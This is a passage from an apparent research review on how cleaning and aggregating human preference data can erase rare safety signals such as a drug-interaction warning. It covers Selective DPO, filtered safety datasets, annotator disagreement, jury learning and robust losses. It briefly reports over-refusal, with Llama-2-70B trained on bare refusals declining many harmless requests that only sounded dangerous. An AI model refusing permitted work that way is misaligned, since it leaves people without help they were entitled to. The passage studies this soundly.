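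This score had a correlation of about 0.93 with the slower measure. Because the scoring model was not trained on the pair, the score shows how well the rest of the data predicts the label. Examples that Feldman and Zhang would call memorized score poorly. If a dataset contains only one methotrexate warning, the models that score it were trained on no others. If it contains five, each scoring model was trained on two of the other four on average.

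Gao and colleagues tested their models on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 general requests with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Selective DPO raised the win rate by 9 to 16 percentage points over ordinary DPO, from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. Part of this gain came from longer answers, which the judge tends to favour. After correction for length, the gains were 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama. Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well, so nearly all the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

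### Are the hard pairs wrong?

If most of the hard pairs had reversed labels, flipping those labels should help. Gao and colleagues tried this on a curated set of about 7,000 pairs. They sorted the pairs by difficulty and flipped the labels of the hardest 40%, but the model still got worse when training reached those pairs. In a second test, on UltraFeedback, they flipped only the labels that conflicted with a separate reward model's preferences. This raised the win rate by 0.6 points for Mistral and 0.4 for Llama, a small fraction of the gain from Selective DPO.

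The first test makes it unlikely that most hard labels are wrong, but many of them still could be. If 30% were wrong, flipping every hard label would leave 70% wrong, so the test would fail to detect the errors.

The examples that Gao and colleagues print suggest that the difficult pairs include both labelling errors and correct judgements. Two of the three hardest pairs have the wrong answer marked as chosen. The three pairs near the 60th percentile of difficulty, where the model's performance began to decline, all have correct labels. One asks for the sum of two long numbers and another for a translation from Japanese into Filipino. The team kept the easiest 60% of this dataset, so these pairs lie at the cut-off. A correct judgement about a Filipino translation is probably rare in a mostly English dataset, and a slightly stricter filter would discard it.

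Larger models also did best when trained on more of the hard pairs. The best share of pairs to keep was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for one with 7 billion and 81% for one with 14 billion. The labels were the same for all three, so many of the extra pairs the larger models used must have carried useful information. This is a reason not to let a small model choose the data for a large one. When Gao and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model to rank pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model, the result was slightly worse than when the larger model ranked them itself.

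The trend also suggests that today's leading models, which are far larger, should need less of this kind of filtering. But three data points are too few to determine the right amount, and the team chose each "best share" by average win rate.

### What a win rate can miss

A general win rate can hide a loss on rare cases, just as average accuracy can. Suppose eight of the 805 test requests concerned dangerous drug interactions, which is more than a general test would probably include. If the filtered Mistral model went from winning 29% of those eight comparisons to winning none, its overall win rate would fall by 0.3 points. The filter's benefit elsewhere was more than 50 times as large. The judge may also miss the danger, as the annotators did, and prefer a confident prescription to a warning, in which case losing the warning would raise the score.

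Gao and colleagues ran no safety tests, but they found a similar loss in mathematics. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, Mistral scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO with half the data, although its win rate had more than doubled. With 60% of the data, it scored 28.6%. The team says the score fell because the filter had removed many mathematical pairs as too difficult and because the model often wrote correct answers in a conversational style that the test did not accept. The other three models lost between 0.8 and 6.1 points compared with ordinary DPO.

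So the tenth of the data that the filter had ranked as too hard accounted for 14 points on a specific skill. A standard mathematics test revealed this effect, but no such test exists for most rare dangers.

### Keeping 12% of the safety data

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used a much harsher filter in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They combined pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset about harmful requests. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classify every answer as safe or unsafe, and kept only the pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. This left 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs, or 11.8%.

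Most of the discarded labels were not mistakes by the annotators. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" means the safer of two answers, and in 82.2% of pairs the safer answer was still unsafe. In HH-RLHF, "rejected" often means less helpful, and 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. In one pair, a user asks for a US senator's home address. The chosen answer agrees to help and the rejected one refuses, so a model that learned safety from this pair would learn that agreeing is safer than refusing.

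There was good reason to drop such pairs, but the filter also dropped every comparison between two unsafe answers or two safe ones. Comparisons between unsafe answers can teach a model that one answer does less harm than another. The methotrexate pair probably falls in the second group, because the judge's rules covered dangerous content, hate speech, sexual material and harassment, and a polite recommendation of a common antibiotic does not obviously break any of them. If the judge rated both answers safe, the filter would delete the warning, no matter how well a model had already learned it.

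The judge's mistakes add to this effect. On 200 model responses, it agreed with human reviewers 93% of the time, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it passed a response that the reviewers considered unsafe. The filter deletes a correct safety pair when the judge wrongly passes the rejected answer, and can keep a pair that rewards unsafe behaviour when the judge wrongly passes the chosen one. Such mistakes are likely to be most common where recognising the danger requires specialist knowledge.

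Kumar and colleagues also sorted the remaining prompts by type of harm and measured how often trained models gave harmful responses to each type.

| Type of harm | Share of training prompts | Harmful responses after ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% |
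| Other, or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 51.8% |

Unqualified professional advice, the closest match to the drug warning, is among the rarest types and has one of the highest failure rates. But rarity can't fully explain the failures, because the rarest type had none and the highest rate belongs to a fairly common type in which the harm is unclear. Still, types that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts had a combined failure rate of 29.7%, compared with 16.5% for the others. A different training schedule, which moves from easy to hard pairs in stages, cut these rates to 7.5% and 4.4%, so changing how a model learns from the data can help rare types considerably.

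None of this shows that the filter caused the gaps, because Kumar and colleagues sorted the prompts only after filtering and trained no model on the original 92,840 pairs. Their nearest comparison, which used 45,175 pairs from a noisier safety dataset called BeaverTails, favours clean data. With ordinary DPO, a Llama model's average rate of harmful responses was 72.2% after training on BeaverTails and 23.6% after training on the smaller, cleaner set. For a Qwen model, the rates were 58.5% and 32.9%. However, the BeaverTails pairs came from only 4,617 prompts, so a lack of variety may explain part of the difference.

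### How much a few hundred safety examples matter

Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of removing correct safety pairs. They randomly removed a quarter or half of the cleaned pairs to test whether their staged method worked with less data. The harmful-response rates below are averages over three sets of dangerous requests.

| Share of clean pairs kept | Qwen3-8B: accuracy on held-out pairs | Qwen3-8B: harmful responses | LLaMA-3-8B: accuracy on held-out pairs | LLaMA-3-8B: harmful responses |
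|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.6% | 4.0% | 91.3% | 11.4% |
| 75% | 87.3% | 16.1% | 90.1% | 10.3% |
| 50% | 84.4% | 46.0% | 87.8% | 12.3% |

The Llama model hardly changed, but the Qwen model became more than ten times as likely to give a harmful response. Qwen's accuracy on held-out preference pairs fell by only five points, so a team that judged its cleaning by that measure would have had little reason to worry. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from single training runs and the smaller dataset also meant fewer training steps. The experiment also started from models with their built-in safety training removed, so a company that adds feedback to a model that still has that training would probably see a smaller effect.

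Far fewer examples can be enough to teach a general habit of refusing. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 2,000 written examples, of which 1,800 were ordinary requests and 200 were harmful requests followed by a refusal. Four of the resulting models, with 9 to 70 billion parameters, complied with 0% to 10% of harmful requests in two tests. The experiment had no comparison model trained without the 200 safety examples, so it doesn't measure how much they contributed. Si and colleagues used so few because Bianchi and others had found that a little safety data makes models much less harmful.

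If 200 safety examples can set a model's behaviour, losing them could undo it. A filter that kept 85% of this dataset would remove 300 examples, more than the whole safety set, but probably not the safety examples themselves. Their refusals all followed a standard wording, so the model should learn them quickly and give them a low loss. The methotrexate warning is harder to learn because it depends on a fact that applies to almost no other request.

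The same experiment shows that a model can learn too broad a rule from a few examples. After training on plain refusals, Llama-2-70B answered only 64% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. When the training examples included a short explanation, written by GPT-4, of why each request was harmful, it answered 96%. A rare correction may therefore be more useful with an explanation than as a bare label, because the model can learn from the explanation which other cases the correction covers.

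### Dangers that everyone recognizes

Safety feedback comes from many people who want different things. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, studied whether a single reward model trained on all their feedback still captures a shared concern for safety. In their simulated robot tasks, each user has a personal goal, such as a preferred speed, but all users apply the same large penalty to unsafe actions.

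They prove that if the penalty is larger than any possible difference in personal reward between two courses of action, every user will prefer every safe course to every unsafe one. A reward model trained on unlimited pooled data will then also prefer every safe course. In the experiments it did so even when one group of users supplied ten times as much data as the others.

The reward model learned the minority's personal goals less well. In one task, the larger group wanted the robot to stand still, the smaller group wanted it to run, and both wanted it to stay out of forbidden areas. The model scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it overvalued standing still and undervalued running. Lin and Brown also prove that once one group's share of the data is large enough, the pooled model ranks all possible courses of action exactly as that group does. With ten options, a share above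 90% is always enough.

This result is reassuring about dangers that every annotator recognizes, such as instructions for building a bomb. The methotrexate warning is also about safety, but annotators who don't know about the interaction don't penalize the confident prescription. In the pooled data, their choices look like a majority preference for direct answers, and the warning looks like a minority goal. So whether a rare safety signal survives pooling depends on how many annotators recognize the danger, as well as how serious it is.

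Lin and Brown also trained robots with their own method, which learns separate skills from different users' preferences, and flipped some of the labels at random. The robots became less safe as the noise increased, but their task performance hardly changed. This supports cleaning, because wrong labels can weaken even a safety rule that everybody shares. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated robots with labels generated by formula. The only language test used one question and three types of answer.

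### Keeping the pairs that a filter would discard

Some researchers use surprise to find the pairs worth keeping. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues wanted reward models that reflect the preferences of people in a particular country. They used data for seven countries, including Chile, Israel and New Zealand, from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot answers, often on controversial subjects.

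They start with a "global" reward model trained on general preference data. If it already agrees with a user's choice, the pair teaches it little about that country, so the method drops the pair. Where the global model disagrees, the method keeps the pair. This is the reverse of trimming. A second step then gives less weight to the strongest disagreements, on the grounds that many of them are mistakes or extreme views. In its basic form,

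weight = p / (1 − p), up to a maximum of 1

where p is the probability that the global model gives to the user's choice. A pair with p = 0.5 keeps its full weight. A pair with p = 0.12, like the methotrexate warning, gets a weight of 0.14. The global model stays fixed, so this weight never recovers during training, unlike a pair's pull under generalized cross-entropy.

Oh and colleagues tested each step separately, so their study comes closest to directly measuring how discounting affects unusual preferences. The first two columns of figures give their results for a small reward model, averaged over the seven countries. The last column follows approximately from the other two, because the global model's accuracy shows that it disagreed with about 41% of the test pairs.

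| Training method | All test pairs | Pairs where the global model disagreed | Pairs where it agreed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model, no further training | 58.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary training on all pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% | 87% |
| Strong disagreements count less | 61.1% | 18.2% | 92% |
| Strong disagreements count more | 56.6% | 46.7% | 64% |
| Only disagreements | 46.9% | 63.0% | 35% |
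| Only disagreements, strong ones count less | 62.7% | 40.6% | 78% |

Discounting the surprising pairs lowered overall accuracy by one point, from 62.1% to 61.1%. On the pairs that set a country's users apart from the global model, accuracy fell by nine points, a third of what the model had learned about them. Better accuracy on the other pairs offset most of this loss in the overall figure. The effect was larger with a different discount setting. Among models trained with the combined method, those with the strongest and weakest discounts had almost the same overall accuracy (60.3% and 60.6%), but accuracy on the distinctive pairs was 18.6% with the strongest discount and 37.9% with the weakest.

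The model trained only on disagreements got about two thirds of the agreed pairs wrong, so it had partly learned to contradict the global model. Combining the two steps gave slightly higher overall accuracy than ordinary training and raised accuracy on the distinctive pairs by 13 points. The choice of pairs also mattered, since in a further test a tuned version of the filter reached 63.7% overall, compared with 60.3% for the same number of pairs chosen at random.

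Oh and colleagues warn that higher accuracy on the distinctive pairs is not always better, since a model could reach it by copying errors and extreme opinions. One of the strongest disagreements in the data involved an answer about slicing a cheesecake that ended in stray computer code. The researchers also define "distinctive" only as disagreement with one reward model, which does not establish what a culture values. A preference about tone may have no right answer for a filter to preserve. But a pharmacist can confirm the drug warning, so losing a third of the accuracy on similar warnings would clearly be harmful. The experiment makes such a loss plausible, but it included no safety corrections.

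### Training for the worst outcomes

Another approach leaves the preference pairs unchanged and alters the training objective. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method that treats alignment as a game between two copies of a language model. Each copy is trained to maximize its average chance of writing the answer people would prefer. The paper replaces that average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes.

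For example, one answer might have a 60% chance of beating any rival. Another might have a 75% chance against four fifths of its rivals and no chance against the remaining fifth. Both win 60% of the time on average. If training instead scores each answer by its average win rate against the fifth of rivals it does worst against, the first answer scores 60% and the second scores zero.

Horwitz and colleagues report that models trained this way won about as often as models trained on the average, and that their safety results improved consistently, including on types of harm held out from training. This counts against the idea that protecting the tail requires giving up general quality. But the version they study most closely guards against bad outcomes across different answers to the same request, so it gives no extra weight to rare kinds of requests. Their framework also allows the same method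 to be applied across prompts or groups of annotators.

The method also depends on knowing which answer people would prefer. If cleaning has removed the drug warnings, a model that estimates those preferences may estimate an 88% chance that people would prefer the confident prescription. Training for the worst case would then make the language model less likely to write the warning. Such methods can make better use of a rare signal that is still in the data, but they cannot restore one that a filter has deleted.

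### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies applies a robust method to safety corrections known to be right and then checks whether the model still follows them. The claim that cleaning removes such signals from language models is therefore an inference from separate findings. The arithmetic and translation pairs show that correct labels on unusual tasks can be hard enough to fall near a filter's cut-off. Oh and colleagues found that discounting surprising pairs can greatly reduce a reward model's accuracy on unusual preferences while barely changing its average accuracy. Removing correct safety pairs made Qwen much more harmful, but the team removed those pairs at random, not with a robust filter.

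There is good reason to doubt the last step. The image classifiers in most of the earlier experiments had to learn a rare group largely from the labelled examples. A language model has usually been trained on a great deal of medical text before it gets any feedback, and it may already have learned that methotrexate and trimethoprim are dangerous together. If so, the warning only has to train the model to mention dangers it has already learned about, and corrections about other drugs could do that too. But thousands of pairs that favour direct answers could train it to leave those dangers out.

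Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, is more pessimistic. He hypothesizes that reward models handle rare cases in specialized parts of the network, which get too little training and which a language model can learn to exploit. He offers no experiment to test this.

A team could test this directly by adding 50 pharmacist-checked warnings, each about a different drug interaction, to an ordinary preference dataset. It would train one model on all the data, another after robust filtering, and a third after deleting the same number of pairs at random. It would then test all three on those 50 interactions and on others absent from the data. If the filtered model missed more of the 50 than the model trained on randomly reduced data, the filter's choice of pairs would be the cause. If all three did equally well, including on the unseen interactions, the deleted warnings would have been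 less valuable than the image experiments suggest.

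## When annotators disagree, is the minority wrong?

A pharmacist can settle the methotrexate question by looking it up. Many oversight signals can't be checked this way, and teams often have several annotators label the same item, then keep only the majority's label in the training data. This removes dissenting labels before any robust method can discount them. How much harm this does depends on why the annotators disagreed.

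### Why annotators disagree

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement about whether an AI system's reply is safe, each of which calls for a different response.

| Source | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to do the task properly | An annotator should judge only the AI's reply but also judges the user's question | Better training and quality checks |
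| Ambiguous instructions | The rules ban "offensive language" without saying whether quoting it in a lesson counts | Clearer rules |
| Differing values | Annotators understand the rules alike but disagree about what is harmful | Deliberation about how to include different views |

A majority vote works reasonably well when disagreement comes from a few careless annotators, since they will usually be outvoted. When the instructions are ambiguous, the vote hides the ambiguity, and annotators will keep splitting on similar items. When annotators hold different values, the smaller group is outvoted every time.

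The drug warning doesn't fit any of these well. The annotators who preferred the confident prescription lacked a fact, so the right response is to ask someone who knows it.

Clearer rules can remove a lot of disagreement. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) compared three groups of 20 people who labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal opinions, the second received a short definition of hate speech, and the third received detailed guidelines. Their agreement scores were 0.20, 0.15 and 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The high score means that people applied the guidelines consistently, but whoever wrote the guidelines had already decided whose idea of hate speech they would apply. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record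 which guideline they used for each item, so that a team could see whether two people had applied different rules or had read the same rule differently.

Experts disagree too. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health, after practising with the scales together for 90 minutes. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies. They disagreed more about replies on suicide than about those on attention disorders.

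One scale measured how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI system. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 because they didn't explicitly remind the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient psychiatrist was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that the lenient psychiatrist scored 4, the strict one scored 163 a 2, so averaging their scores would give those 163 replies a 3, which neither psychiatrist gave them.

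A rule saying whether the reminder is compulsory would probably end most of this dispute, so the instructions were ambiguous. But writing that rule would mean choosing between two defensible views, so the dispute is also about values. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous instructions and differences in values are often hard to tell apart. With only three psychiatrists, the study can't show how common either view is in the profession.

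### Working out an annotator's rules

Asking annotators to explain every label is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, instead infer each annotator's rules from the labels alone. They call the result an annotator policy model:

1. GPT-4o lists the words and phrases in a dataset that bear on safety, and the team merges similar ones. For BeaverTails this left 483 concepts, such as "weaponry" and "drug acquisition".
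2. A second AI model marks which concepts are present in each text, about ten on average.
3. For each annotator, a simple program learns which concepts, or combinations of concepts, go with the label "unsafe".

The learned rules are short enough to read. One set labels a text unsafe if it mentions weaponry, or if it mentions both drug types and an exchange of goods or services. A text that triggers no rule counts as safe. Because every annotator's rules use the same concepts, the team can compare two annotators by listing the rules that only one of them has.

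The team first tested the method on language models acting as annotators. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the rules the method learned for each copy differed in just that way. For five ordinary language-model annotators, the method predicted 71–83% of labels on a part of BeaverTails about drugs and weapons. But across BeaverTails and a second dataset, the version with readable rules caught only 47–78% of the texts that an annotator had called unsafe. The method can reveal an annotator's regular habits but would easily miss an objection that somebody raised once.

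### What 123 people thought was unsafe

The team then used human ratings from DICES, a dataset that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built to study disagreement about safety. In its smaller part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater answered 16 questions about possible harms, and a single "yes" made that rater's verdict "unsafe", so the verdict is sensitive to slips. A rater who wrongly clicked "yes" 2% of the time on each question would label 28% of harmless conversations "unsafe".

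Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These checks are based on how raters worked and don't penalize unusual opinions, so they are much less likely to discard rare signals than removing people who often disagree with the majority.

Safety experts who write the rating guidelines also labelled every conversation. In about 105 of the 350 conversations (30%), the experts chose "unsafe" while most of the crowd chose "safe". The reverse happened in only 4%. The experts' labels show how the company means its rules to apply, which isn't the same as the truth. Even so, using the majority vote would have labelled those 105 or so conversations "safe" and treated the raters who agreed with the experts as dissenters.

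Oesterling and colleagues compared the rules they learned for each rater with rules learned from the experts' labels. Some raters had failed to follow the task by calling a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, although the chatbot's reply was fine. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of contradicting a harmful remark, or when it asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts considered these replies safe, but the guidelines didn't clearly cover them, and the objections are reasonable.

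They also learned a separate set of rules from each demographic group's majority vote. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education called the suggestion unsafe and those with a high-school education or less called it safe, which could reflect a difference in knowledge as much as in values.

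For most groups, the learned rules picked out conversations that the group had called unsafe and the overall majority had called safe. A model trained on the majority's labels would learn that the replies in these conversations are safe.

Some of these differences would arise even if background had no effect on ratings. Suppose every rater has a 45% chance of calling a certain conversation unsafe. Most of the full crowd will probably say "safe", but a group of 13, the size of the multiracial group after the exclusions, has a 36% chance of an "unsafe" majority. Oesterling and colleagues also appear to have used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues excluded.

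Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design. Among racial groups, Latine raters agreed most with one another by one measure, but White raters did by two others. A group's verdict on one conversation is therefore weak evidence that it holds a distinct view. The evidence would be much stronger if the group raised the same objection across many conversations.

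### The same words, different labels

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) looks for signs of careless labelling in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts.

Annotators split only between "hate speech" and "offensive" on 405 (42.6%) of the 950 contested posts in the test set. Muhumuza and colleagues stress this as evidence that people draw the line between offence and hatred in different places. But the other 545 posts each had at least one "normal" label, so annotators disagreed about whether more than half of the contested posts were harmful at all.

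For the posts that annotators split between "hate speech" and "offensive", the team compared the words each annotator had marked. They divided the number of words that both annotators had marked by the number that at least one had marked. If one person marks four words and another marks three of those four, the overlap is 0.75. Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 58.2% had an overlap above 0.5, and some had marked exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs with different labels and 0.57 for pairs with the same label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

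Annotators who clicked at random would have marked different words, so this is good evidence against random clicking. It is weaker evidence against hasty reading, because anyone who skims a post with one obvious slur will mark the slur. It also doesn't show whether the annotators disagreed because of differing values or unclear instructions, since two people can weigh the same slur differently if the instructions didn't say what counts as hate speech.

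The team then trained BERT in three ways. The first version used the majority's label. The second used "soft labels", which keep the vote as proportions, such as two thirds hate speech and one third offensive. The third learned to predict each of 106 annotators' labels separately and averaged the predictions.

| Result on test posts | Majority label | Soft labels | Separate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
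| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, contested posts labelled offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Contested posts where the model sided with a minority label | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Average confidence when wrong, hate speech versus offensive | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change to training can recover what the majority vote discarded, and that the fix must come earlier, in how annotators label. The results don't quite support that. The accuracy figures apparently count a prediction as right only if it matches the majority's label, so a model that learned the minority's view would score worse. An annotator picked at random from the three would match the majority on every unanimous post but on only 67% of the posts with a two-to-one split. That gap of 33 percentage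 points is wider than the gap for any of the models (22 to 28 points).

The other two measures are more informative. Neither soft labels nor separate predictions made the model agree with the minority noticeably more often. This is unsurprising, because a soft label of two thirds to one third still favors the majority, and averaging the predictions for 106 annotators amounts to taking another vote. The model's confidence did improve, which matters because a model that is only 50% confident can pass a post to a human reviewer, while one that is 71% confident and wrong probably won't.

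The study covers one dataset and one small model. With three annotators per post, a lone dissent may be a considered judgement or a mistake. Information about the annotators' backgrounds might have helped to distinguish the two, but HateXplain doesn't include it.

### What robust losses do to a split vote

A preference dataset can keep every vote as a separate pair, which avoids the majority rule at first. But the training loss can bring it back. Suppose a share s of the annotators prefer the minority's answer, and the model gives that answer a probability p. The average of the ordinary loss is

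−s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = s. If 30% of annotators dissent, a model that can fit the votes exactly will learn 30%.

Smoothing, with an assumed error rate e, counts each vote as 1 − e for the recorded answer and e for the other one. The minority's answer then receives 1 − e from each dissenter and e from everybody else:

p = s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e

Loss correction subtracts the second part instead of adding it, and rescales:

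p = [s(1 − e) − (1 − s)e] / (1 − 2e) = (s − e) / (1 − 2e)

The same reasoning works for the losses that fade out surprising examples. Generalized cross-entropy raises the odds to a power:

p / (1 − p) = [s / (1 − s)]^(1 / (1 − q))

When q = 0.7, the odds are raised to the power 3.3, so odds below one shrink quickly. The average sigmoid loss, s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p, is linear in p, and it is lowest at p = 0 whenever the dissenting share s is below one half.

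| Loss | 10% dissent | 30% dissent | 45% dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 30% | 45% |
| Smoothing, e = 0.1 | 18% | 34% | 46% |
| Loss correction, e = 0.1 | 0% | 25% | 44% |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.1% | 6% | 34% |
| Sigmoid | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Loss correction assumes that one vote in ten is an error, so it attributes a 10% dissent entirely to error. That is right if everybody agrees and one click in ten is a slip, but if one annotator in ten holds a different view, the method erases that view. When dissent is below 10%, the formula gives a negative number, so the loss has no minimum and training keeps lowering the probability of the minority's answer. Smoothing raises a 10% dissent to 18%, but this doesn't help the dissenters, because smoothing would also turn a unanimous vote into a 10% dissent. The sigmoid loss, which did well against random errors in the experiments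 by Nishimori and colleagues, amounts to a majority vote.

Even ordinary training only partly protects the minority's preference. A reward model that has learned that 30% of annotators prefer the minority's answer still scores the majority's answer 0.85 points higher, and generalized cross-entropy widens the gap to 2.8 points. In either case the language model learns to favour the majority's answer, so preserving the proportions in the data doesn't determine which answer users will see.

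### When dissent should lose

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) argues that most annotation needs a single answer for each item, and that the useful part of the labels is what annotators have in common. Many tasks do have a right answer. If one annotator in ten says Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model should not learn to give that answer a 10% chance.

Treating every objection as binding would be worse than a majority vote for most purposes. If each of 104 raters wrongly flags a harmless reply 1% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one will flag it, and a model trained on those flags would refuse many reasonable requests. Strict automated judges can have a similar problem. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), human annotators overturned about 11% of such a judge's "unsafe" verdicts but fewer than 2% of its "safe" ones.

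Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues instead that if 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the pooled votes will serve the 40% badly every time. She proposes adapting the model to each user while keeping safety limits that apply to everybody. Personalization works for tone and length but doesn't help with the methotrexate warning. That warning belongs among the shared limits, and someone still has to decide whose judgement sets them.

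### Five ways to count the votes

An invented example shows how the rules differ. A thousand annotators, including 50 members of the small religious community and 20 pharmacists, judge three replies. All 50 members and 70 other annotators object to the joke about funeral rites. Only the 20 pharmacists object to the confident prescription of trimethoprim. Ten annotators who aren't pharmacists object to a harmless suggestion of paracetamol and vitamin C because they believe the combination is deadly.

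| Rule | Joke | Trimethoprim | Vitamin C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Soft labels | 12% object | 2% object | 1% object |
| Jury with 7 of 12 seats for the relevant group | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Blocked if most of any group objects | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Blocked if anybody objects | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The majority vote misses the dangerous prescription. Soft labels record the objection, but an objection from the 2% of annotators who are pharmacists looks almost the same as one from 1% who are mistaken. A cut-off is unlikely to work well, because one low enough to catch the pharmacists' objections would also block almost anything that a few people dislike.

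In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), a model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment, using the comment's text and the annotator's past ratings and group memberships. A team then decides what mix of people should sit on a jury of, say, twelve. The program draws many juries that fit that mix, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and returns the median jury's verdict. The team can change the mix for different subjects, and could give pharmacists most of the seats for questions about drugs.

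Gordon and colleagues tested this on 107,620 comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. A standard model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average, and theirs by 0.61. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only annotators' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the gain came from learning about individuals. They also asked online moderators to design juries. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of annotators, and the juries changed 14% of the decisions. Whether the new decisions were better depends on whether the moderators chose the right people.

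The number of seats each group gets on the jury matters as much as which groups are included. With four pharmacists out of twelve, the jury in the example would vote eight to four for the dangerous prescription. It would be simpler to let the pharmacists decide a question of fact.

Oesterling and colleagues suggest something close to the any-group rule. They would add the rules learned from under-represented groups to those learned from the majority, so that the combined model flags whatever any of these groups considers harmful. Because their rules can only make a text count as more unsafe, this can't help a group whose ordinary speech the majority wrongly flags. The any-group rule also causes refusals when groups differ only by chance. Suppose again that every DICES rater has a 45% chance of calling a conversation unsafe, regardless of background. Then there is an 84% chance that at least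 one of the five racial groups has an "unsafe" majority. At 30% per rater, this falls to 13%, so most of the unnecessary blocking affects borderline conversations. Requiring an objection to recur on similar items before it counts would reduce that blocking, but it would also delay the response to a warning given only once.

Both the jury and the any-group rule require a team to know who gave each label and something about that person. Gordon and colleagues' program does not allow jurors from a group with too few annotators in the data, and pharmacists could easily be such a group. Muhumuza and colleagues could not test jury learning on HateXplain because the dataset lacks information on annotators' backgrounds, and Omar and colleagues note that many datasets don't even record who gave each label.

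## Can rare examples be kept when nobody has marked them?

Separate thresholds for drug questions and extra jury seats for pharmacists depend on marks that most preference datasets lack. Some methods try to keep rare examples without such marks, based on how an example's loss changes over time, where it ranks among the other losses, what labels similar examples have, or whether the example agrees with a small set of checked examples. Researchers have tested most of these methods on images, and none of the tests below involves rare safety corrections.

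### A trial for doubtful examples

Small-loss selection can keep excluding a rare example because its loss is high, and the loss stays high partly because the network never trains on it. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, try to solve this by occasionally training on such examples. They argue that the loss should fall after a few tries if the label is right and the network just has not trained on the example enough, but will fall slowly if the label is wrong.

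Their method, CNLCU, uses two networks that choose examples for each other, as co-teaching does, but ranks the examples by a score instead of the current loss:

score = average recent loss − allowance

allowance = s × (t + s log(2t) / t²) / (n − s)

Here t is the number of recent passes in the average, n is the number of those passes in which the network selected the example, and s is a setting. The score is the low end of a range of plausible values for the example's loss. The range is widest for examples that the network has rarely selected, so their scores are lowered the most. The average uses log(1 + L + L²/2) in place of each loss L to keep single spikes from dominating it.

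If the network has never selected an example, n is zero and the printed formula turns the allowance into a large penalty. That would exclude the examples that most need a trial, so the calculation below starts n at 1. It uses five passes and s = 0.1, the largest value Xia and colleagues tried.

| Pair | Loss | Average after damping | n | Allowance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday pair, selected in every pass | 1.50 | 1.29 | 6 | 0.08 | 1.20 |
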